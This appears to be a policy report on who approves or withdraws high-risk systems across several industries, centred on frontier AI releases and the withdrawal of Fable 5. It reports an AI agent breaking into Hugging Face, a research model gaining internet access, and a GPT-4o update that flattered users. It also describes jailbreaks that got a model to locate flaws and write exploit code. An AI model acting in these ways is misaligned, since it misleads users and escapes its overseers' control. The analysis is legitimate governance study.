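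A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was the company's first model at this level. OpenAI still released it, because a model that crosses the threshold needs different safeguards but can still be released.

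Thresholds can go out of date. In August OpenAI said its original framework, most of which it wrote in December 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Staff may use a model for months before the public does, so OpenAI now also has checks at earlier stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Models in training have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

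An incident in July shows why the middle stage is useful. OpenAI had given some staff a model designed for long tasks, and it failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

OpenAI also wants a safety case for each major training run. In September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match. Waymo's task is easier because it can at least list the roads and weather its cars will face.

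Most of the people who can block a release belong to the developer's own organization. OpenAI's safety committee, which answers to the nonprofit that oversees the company, can halt a release. Its chair testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). This testimony is some evidence that the committee does more than approve what management sends it.

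### What Europe and California require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. A developer that signs it must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, check each model against that standard before selling it in the EU, and send a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer does not need the office's approval before selling the model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

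California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law sets no minimum level of safety for models, and the state cannot use it to block a release.

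*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy while letting companies design their own precautions. US carmakers use almost the same phrase as the paper's title to describe vehicle self-certification, but verification under SB 53 is weaker. NHTSA can buy a car and test it against a federal standard, whereas California can mainly check whether a developer kept its own promises. Ziosi accepts that the state needs to get better at evaluating models. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53.

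In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document that explains how its practices meet the California law and the EU code. Before release, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over the model. OpenAI says its approach to harmful manipulation of people is still at an early stage.

### A voluntary review with secret criteria

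On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary process for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government select together. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

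An official said the framework was complete by the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House then decided not to publish it (Forlini, 2026), and it was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves. To be covered, a model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework defines neither term clearly. In September, another article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), quoted a source who summed up the definition as "you know what I mean".

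Keeping the hacking test secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. The need for secrecy is much less clear for the rest of the framework, since publishing the rules on who conducts the review or how a developer can challenge the result would not help anyone cheat.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. However, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden) suggests that developers who stay out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

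Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order and almost two months before the framework was ready.

### From selected partners to the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Fortune (2026) reported around 40 organisations, and Anthropic later said there were roughly 50.

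On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries. It also said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a public release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were strong enough. The company had doubled the staff working on them during the previous month, so it may have been close to finishing them when it made the earlier statement. Dianne Na Penn, one of its heads of product, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic released the model then because it had grown more confident in the safeguards. But its condition for release was that the safeguards "reliably prevent misuse", which outsiders cannot check as they could a published score.

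Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with separate AI systems called classifiers that look for dangerous requests and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. If a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user is told.

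Anthropic could not list every use of Fable 5, but it could try to exclude the ones that worried it most. This gives a general-purpose model something like an intended use.

The classifiers face the same trade-off as a medical test. Anthropic set them to flag many harmless requests so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones, and said at launch that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Suppose there are 10 million sessions a day and one in 10,000 is a real attempt to do harm. If 5% of sessions trigger a classifier, and the classifiers catch every real attempt, 1,000 of the 500,000 flagged sessions are dangerous, or one in 500. Only the 5% is based on Anthropic's figures. A false alarm usually just means the user gets a weaker answer. False alarms matter more to biologists, because most of their questions went to Opus 4.8.

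### What the tests before release could show

A jailbreak is a method of getting round a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 so slow and expensive to find that it could detect and stop attackers before they did much damage. It also began keeping all customers' data for 30 days to help with this. It did not claim that the model could resist every jailbreak.

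Anthropic reported at launch that outsiders who were offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak had spent more than 1,000 hours looking without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

Under the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success is compatible with a rate as high as one success every 333 hours. At that rate, 1,000 people trying for ten hours each would succeed 30 times on average. The real number may be far lower, but attackers can share what they learn and may be more skilled than the testers. The search was useful evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but it could not rule out someone finding one after the release, and it provided little evidence about narrow ones.

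### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The Commerce Department uses export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, and giving a foreign citizen access to it can count as an export even inside the US. The directive required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

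The withdrawal took less than five hours. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute, and the model stopped working at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic could act so fast because the model runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, and there were no copies on customers' machines to track down.

The directive gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic learned that the concern related to a reported jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

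The directive may not have been the government's first request. Politico reported that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### Was the jailbreak a good enough reason?

The government said publicly that it acted because hostile actors might get round the safeguards and misuse the models. It did not publish the evidence or say how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a withdrawal.

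Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the flaws it revealed were minor and already known. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing a model whenever someone finds a narrow one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also objected to the process, saying that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

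Anthropic's best argument was based on comparing Fable 5 with other models. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code to exploit one of the flaws. If that is right, an attacker could still get that code from eight other models after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

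However, Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. It had also justified the release by the strength of its safeguards, so a jailbreak within days was a fair reason to look for other weaknesses, even if the first was narrow and led to nothing dangerous. That supports an urgent investigation more clearly than a complete shutdown.

Anthropic's comparison also has the same weakness as the FDA's chains of equivalent devices. If a jailbreak is acceptable whenever other public models can already do what it unlocks, each risky release makes the next one easier to defend.

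The jailbreak explains only part of the directive. Mythos 5's users already had access without the cybersecurity safeguards, so the jailbreak made little difference to them. A ban based on nationality also left Americans free to use the jailbreak until Anthropic disabled the model for everyone. The directive makes more sense if officials were worried about foreigners having such a capable model at all, but they did not say so publicly.

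The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that restricting the models may have been legitimate. The think tank, which opposes Trump politically, objects mainly to the lack of legal authority, published standards and judicial review. It warns that a president could use such a power to punish a company or favour its rivals. That concern was especially relevant to Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This history does not show that the directive was retaliation, but without published criteria Anthropic had no good way to find out whether it was.

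Five Democratic senators also wrote to the White House to ask for its criteria and question the basis for the restrictions, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

### How Fable 5 came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, after nearly three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

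Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. A 99% block rate would be weak protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice someone making 100 attempts. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

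Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, their view is hard to reconcile with the decision to withdraw the model. The center may not have finished its tests by 12 June, or other officials may have wanted a higher standard.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. These promises concern later models and did not make Fable 5 safer.

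Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. Their draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first two. A shared scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June. The draft describes how quickly a developer should respond, but does not yet include a score at which the developer should withdraw the model.

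### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

On 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release.

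The delay lasted about 12 days, well within the order's limit of 30, although the framework was not yet ready. Under the order, the government sees a model before any trusted partner does, but GPT-5.6's partners were already using it while officials decided on access for everyone else.

Critics see the release of GPT-5.6 as evidence that the US now has a licensing system in practice. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, and there is no public evidence that officials threatened the company. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's best model off the market, so it had good reason to doubt that it could refuse. For users, the result was much the same as pre-market approval, except that nobody published the standard GPT-5.6 had to meet.

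### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with a fault that capability thresholds would not have caught. The update made the model flatter users excessively, praise bad ideas and support doubtful decisions. OpenAI began reversing it three days later, after users had posted many examples online.

According to OpenAI's account, published that May, the update had passed the usual tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because the results looked good.

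The trial with users was a poor check on this fault, because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI believed that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training had contributed to the problem. Epic's first sepsis model could also score well for the wrong reason, by picking up on treatment that doctors had already begun.

OpenAI could restore the previous version in about a day. It said it would start testing for flattery and would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the scores were good. The reversal was fast partly because the fault was obvious in ordinary conversations. Users would have been much slower to notice a gradual decline, as with a sepsis model.

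### The position in December 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. People can still use the models it has released. Unlike the withdrawal in June, the pause was the company's own decision, and the company will decide when the filters are good enough.

Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making its models more capable.

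Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes these steps but considers them far too small. Forecasters at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. That estimate concerns the overall pace of AI, and six weeks could still make a real difference to the security of one model if Anthropic uses the time well.

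OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access. In July, one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Both incidents happened before any public release. According to Axios, the federal framework had no process as of September for companies to tell the public about harm caused by unreleased models. The state laws did not cover the Hugging Face incident.

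The federal review is still officially voluntary, although Anthropic and several of its critics want Congress to create a formal power to block releases. Until Congress does, a developer can follow its own framework and publish everything California requires without knowing what would lead the government to withdraw its model.

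## How the four industries' decisions compare

The US government withdrew Claude Fable 5 without having said in advance what would justify a withdrawal. Medicine, road transport, finance and policing have had longer to work out who may release a system and who may stop it, and they have reached different answers. The table summarises usual practice in the nine industry cases. Its rows on medicine and road transport describe the US.

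| Industry | Who decides | What they approve | Comparator | How use grows | Who sees field data | Who can stop it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The FDA for devices, hospitals for exempt software, Utah for its pilots | A device for an intended use, or a temporary trial | A target score, an earlier device or a doctor's judgement | Open sale once authorised; in Utah, less review after a set number of cases | Hospitals and makers; regulators see reports of harm | A hospital or Utah at once; the FDA by order if makers do not act |
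| Road transport | The maker for the vehicle, California's DMV for driverless service | A vehicle, then its deployment in stated conditions | Federal standards for the vehicle, human drivers for the software | Test miles, then permits, then the company's own expansion | The company; NHTSA sees crash reports | The company within a day; the DMV within weeks; NHTSA usually after months or years |
| Finance | The bank or trading firm; a supervisor for market risk models | A model or algorithm for a given use | Actual losses and defaults | The firm raises its own limits | The firm; supervisors see what they ask for | Automatic limits before an order leaves the firm; a supervisor by withdrawing approval |
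| Policing | The police, sometimes with a council's consent | A deployment or a policy on searches | None that the law fixes | The police buy more cameras or run more searches | The police | The police at once; a court after months or years |

Whoever runs a system can nearly always stop it fastest, but usually has the most to lose by stopping it. Outside authorities are slower, and the delay depends largely on what they have to prove. California suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the crash. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot took 28 months to produce a recall.

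### Who has to prove what

In the US, the maker of a new medical device must show that the device is good enough before selling it, whereas NHTSA has to find a fault in a car after it is sold. Both systems should reach the same decision when the evidence is strong, so the burden of proof matters when the evidence is unclear.

IDx-DR's trial shows how much the burden of proof can matter. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. With 198 diseased participants, the test needed to detect about 81% of them to do that with 95% confidence. If IDx could instead have sold the test unless the FDA proved that its sensitivity was below 75%, the FDA would have needed a result below about 69%. A result between 69% and 81% would prove neither claim, so the test would be sold only if the burden of proof were on the FDA. With 2,000 diseased participants, this unclear range would shrink to between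 73% and 77%. The burden of proof therefore matters most for new products, which usually have the least evidence.

One good reason to put the burden of proof on the maker is that it has the product and can pay for a trial. If the regulator has to prove harm instead, the maker may benefit from not looking for it. But some evidence cannot exist before release. Waymo could not have driven 271 million miles without a safety driver if it had needed that record before removing the driver. Requiring full proof of safety in advance would have kept its driverless cars off the road, and any injuries they have prevented would have happened.

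Both industries have exceptions to their usual pattern. In medicine, Epic released its first sepsis model without having to prove anything to a regulator, and a 510(k) applicant often has to prove only that its device is equivalent to one already on the market. In road transport, California requires companies to get a permit before they offer driverless rides, and Zoox had to show that its unusual vehicle was as safe as one that met the standards.

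In finance, who bears the burden of proof depends on the model. A bank must convince its supervisor before using its own market risk model to set its capital, but with a credit scoring model, an examiner has to find the problem. In policing, people who think a system is unlawful usually have to sue, although the Bridges ruling established that a British force must take reasonable steps to check its software for bias.

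### Where numerical thresholds work

Numerical thresholds are most common where outcomes are frequent and someone can soon tell whether the system was right. IDx found 198 people with the disease in about six months, and expert readers could grade their eyes. A bank learns every trading day whether its losses exceeded its forecast. Road deaths are too rare for a new company to demonstrate a low death rate, so California relies on test miles and a safety case.

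People also have to agree on what counts as a correct answer. One study of Epic's second model counted more than twice as many sepsis cases under one definition as under another. A rule that a model must catch 60% of cases would mean little until someone chose a definition.

Even when outcomes are frequent and measurable, somebody needs the authority to set a numerical limit and a reason to do so. In policing, the National Physical Laboratory measured how often the police database software returned the wrong person, but no British law set a limit based on the results. Utah had both the authority and a reason when it required doctors to agree with Nolla's system in at least 95% of cases.

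Regulators sometimes count how much a system has been used because they can't easily measure how well it performs. California's 100,000 test miles and the 250 patients in the first stage of Doctronic's original agreement are thresholds of this kind. A bad system can also reach them if nobody notices its mistakes.

### Who bears the harm

Knight Capital lost its own money when its software failed, so other brokers had an obvious reason to check their systems. Companies can also lose customers over a bad product. A passenger who distrusts robotaxis, for example, can take an ordinary taxi.

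This correction is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. The woman Cruise's car dragged was not a passenger. Patients are customers of the hospital, but the hospital chooses the sepsis model, and few patients would know it had one. A rejected borrower can try another bank, but this doesn't help much if that bank uses a similar model.

In policing, the software company's customer is the police, and a person they wrongly stop or arrest can't switch to another vendor. Market pressure can even make false matches more likely. British police chiefs lowered the match threshold for database searches because forces complained of fewer leads. Forces benefit from the useful leads, but much of the harm from false ones falls on innocent people. Robert Williams received compensation, but only more than four years after his arrest, and the city paid it.

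Lawsuits and elections can partly replace the market. But people who never learn why the police suspected them cannot sue, and most voters, especially White ones, may never experience a false match. The case for outside approval is therefore stronger in policing than in most of finance, yet policing has less of it. An approval process would also have to consider crime victims, who are outsiders too and may suffer if police lose a useful tool.

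### What the industries have in common

All four industries have some version of a stated use for the system, evidence from people who did not build it, and a record of failures, but none has all three everywhere.

A stated use may be a device's label, the roads and weather in which a robotaxi may drive, or the purpose a bank records for its model. Detroit police had no policy on face recognition for nearly two years after buying it. Tesla stated that drivers using Autopilot must watch the road, but the car did too little to enforce this.

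How independent the checkers are of the builders varies a lot. An independent reading centre graded the images in IDx's trial. A bank's validators work for the bank but did not build the model. Everyone who decides on a Waymo release works for Waymo. Epic's first sepsis model had been on the market for about three years before outsiders published a validation. The National Physical Laboratory is independent of the British police, but its results do not bind them.

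Failures are best recorded in road transport and medicine, where the public can look up recalls, but those records omit robotaxis' near misses and the gradual decline in a sepsis model's performance. Banks count the days when losses exceed their forecasts, but they cannot count the applicants they refused who would have repaid. Failures are most poorly recorded in policing. Detroit has not published its audit of past arrests, and the count of known wrongful arrests in the US comes from the ACLU, not from the police.

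### Common rules in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, are attempts to apply common rules across these industries. The EU's Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. Apart from its bans and its separate duties for general-purpose models, its strictest rules are for systems it classes as high-risk.

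A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the high-risk uses. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, but not detecting fraud. They also include remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by their faces or other physical features without their active involvement.

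The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of identifying a burglary suspect from a CCTV image, which is similar to the search that led to Williams's arrest. The Act is stricter about live biometric identification, which it bans police from using in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack.

The EU treats cars separately because it has its own vehicle approval law. Under the Act as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most high-risk duties do not apply to cars directly, and lawmakers are supposed to add matching requirements to the vehicle law later. The vehicle law already requires an authority to approve a new type of car before sale, as in Britain. The American practice of leaving most of the burden to the regulator after sale is therefore a policy choice rather than a necessity for cars.

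### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. These include risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The Act sets no minimum accuracy score.

Who assesses an AI system depends on its use. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of credit scoring systems assess their own systems, without an outside body. Providers of some police tools, such as software that evaluates the reliability of evidence, do the same. A high-risk medical device normally goes to a notified body, an organisation that the authorities have approved to assess products. It checks the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment.

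The provider of a biometric system may assess the system itself if it fully applies official EU standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment. If the system is for the police, a public supervisory authority carries out that assessment, so the provider can't choose a notified body that it expects to be lenient.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management. Finishing the rest could reduce outside scrutiny of face recognition, because more providers would be able to assess themselves.

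The common rules therefore keep many of the differences between industries. A provider of credit scoring software certifies itself, as a US carmaker does, while most makers of high-risk medical devices need outside approval. Because rejected applicants bear much of the harm from a faulty credit scoring model, self-assessment is harder to justify there than for a product whose faults mainly cost its maker money. But notified bodies might not have enough staff to examine every scoring model. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

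A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment. But if the system keeps learning after release, the provider can describe the expected changes in the first assessment and then make them without a new assessment. The FDA's change control plans work similarly.

### Monitoring and incident reports

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use. A duty like this could catch gradual declines in performance that hospital staff have no reason to report. But Article 72 excludes sensitive operational data held by the police, so a face recognition company may not learn which of its matches were wrong.

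The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or the provider's breach was widespread. The authority must then take appropriate measures within 7 days. NHTSA has no comparable deadline for acting on a crash report.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as well as deaths and serious injuries. A wrongful arrest after a false match could therefore count, although most accident reporting systems would not cover it. However, providers can report only the incidents they hear about. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of rights breaches,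 because device law already covers injuries.

### The postponed dates

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for listed uses, including credit scoring and police biometrics, were due to apply in August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it did so because the standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. So there is no evidence yet of how well the common rules work.

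Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Selling a single unit before then is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. The exemption gives providers a reason to avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make a system more accurate or less biased. Systems meant for public authorities, including the police, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

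Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment's changes are "more cosmetic than real". That is largely fair for credit scoring and biometrics, whose main requirements have changed little. The changes for products are more substantial. The amendment moved machinery into the same group as cars, so the AI requirements for machinery will be in machinery law. It also lets the Commission limit requirements that other product laws already cover, as long as this does not reduce protection.

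The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a proposed reform of EU device law could remove medical devices from the AI Act as well. Its members have a commercial interest in outside assessment. The European Parliament's health committee has approved its own version of the reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the reform is not yet final. If it does remove medical devices, the Act's common rules will still apply directly to credit scoring and police face recognition, but not to cars or most medical devices.

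## Which elements transfer to general-purpose frontier models

The EU set separate duties for general-purpose models instead of applying its high-risk rules to them. Other industries' methods for deciding on release depend on conditions such as a stated use or countable failures, and frontier models meet only some of these conditions.

### What approval needs in order to work

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed to Congress an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI, and others have made similar proposals. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether such a regime suits frontier models. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a regulator's veto. The veto gives companies a reason to test thoroughly, and the regulator bases its decision on the tests. Drug companies also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust, because they need permission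 for their next product. AI developers should have the same incentive, because they release new models often.

Other conditions carry over less well. A drug is a specific molecule, so what happens to a thousand patients who take it is good evidence about the next thousand. A frontier model is less fixed, because customers can train it further on their own data or connect it to tools that let it act, and either change can make it more dangerous than the version the regulator tested. The company that deploys a model may also know much less about it than the company that built it.

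Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, too. Many drugs strain the liver, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage. But nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a frontier model, let alone say how likely each problem is. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

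A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, but a model can help someone attack a country that never approved it. Thieves could also steal a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) before any release, whereas an unsuccessful drug usually goes unused. A regulator that checked models only at release would have missed OpenAI's incidents this summer and autumn, which involved unreleased models.

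Carpenter and Ezell still think approval could become workable if high costs keep the number of developers small and regulators can detect large training runs from the computing power they use. They also point out that drug approval developed gradually. A 1906 law let the US government inspect and remove drugs already on sale, but the government did not generally review drugs before sale until the 1930s or require proof of effectiveness until 1962. They acknowledge that a catastrophe might happen while regulators are still learning.

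### Should the evaluator be able to block a release?

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for a federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

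In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the government should have more power and that a release should be "blocked or reversed" if the AI does not meet high safety standards. He takes aviation as his model. The analogy supports testing by outsiders, but aircraft are easier to test. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces in flight, whereas nobody knows how hard attackers will try to defeat a model's safeguards. Amodei expects the analogy to fail if models become a threat to humanity as a whole, and he thinks stricter rules may then be necessary.

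Anthropic's detailed plan (2026) is more tentative than the essay. It covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. It would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An outside evaluator would review each developer's risk assessment.

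Anthropic offers several options for enforcement. In one, a government agency could act if the developer had not done the required work, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if either of them had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, block its next models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It might have to win a court case first.

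Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. According to BillTrack50, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The table compares the three plans.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | CAISI before release, plus private auditors | An independent evaluator, private or public | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers |
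| Power to stop a release | None | Several options, on listed grounds | Emergency orders only |
| Power over models in use | None | Restrictions in extreme cases | Emergency orders |
| State laws | Replaced where they cover the same frontier risks | Replaced only if the federal law is at least as strict | Replaced for new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, criticises OpenAI's plan in detail. She argues that an evaluation without a veto is close to advice. Bad publicity and lawsuits can discipline a company after ordinary harm, but they cannot undo a catastrophe. She also criticises the deadline, which would let through the most unevaluated models when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI could evaluate 12 models a year and developers submitted 15,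 three would be released unevaluated. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. That would help with a temporary rush, but if the shortage lasted, the backlog would grow by three models a year.

One advantage of OpenAI's plan is that no official could suppress a model. Anthropic's option is meant to provide the same protection by forbidding the agency to act on its own view of the risk. However, if intelligence agencies learned of a danger that the evaluator had missed, the agency could not block the model because of it. The option also leaves most of the burden of proof on the government, because a developer that had done the required work could release a model if the evidence was unclear.

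### Delay, incumbents and political misuse

Requiring approval delays useful models as well as dangerous ones. If a developer replaced its best model every four months, a 30-day review would take up about a quarter of each model's time as the developer's newest. The delay also affects people who would use the model to find and fix security flaws.

Approval can also protect large companies from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but Khan warns that compulsory evaluations could still act as an entry fee for a company trying to reach the frontier. For example, a $5 million evaluation would cost a company earning $500 million a year 1% of its revenue, but a company earning $50 billion only 0.01%. Charging developers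 in proportion to their revenue would remove most of this disadvantage.

The most serious objection to a legal power to block models is political misuse, such as blocking a model to punish its developer. But the government withdrew Fable 5 without any law written for the purpose, so leaving the power out of the law does not prevent misuse. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a shift towards "ad hoc government control" of AI. A law with published grounds and fast judicial review would at least make misuse easier to challenge, although a company losing sales every day might give in before the court ruled.

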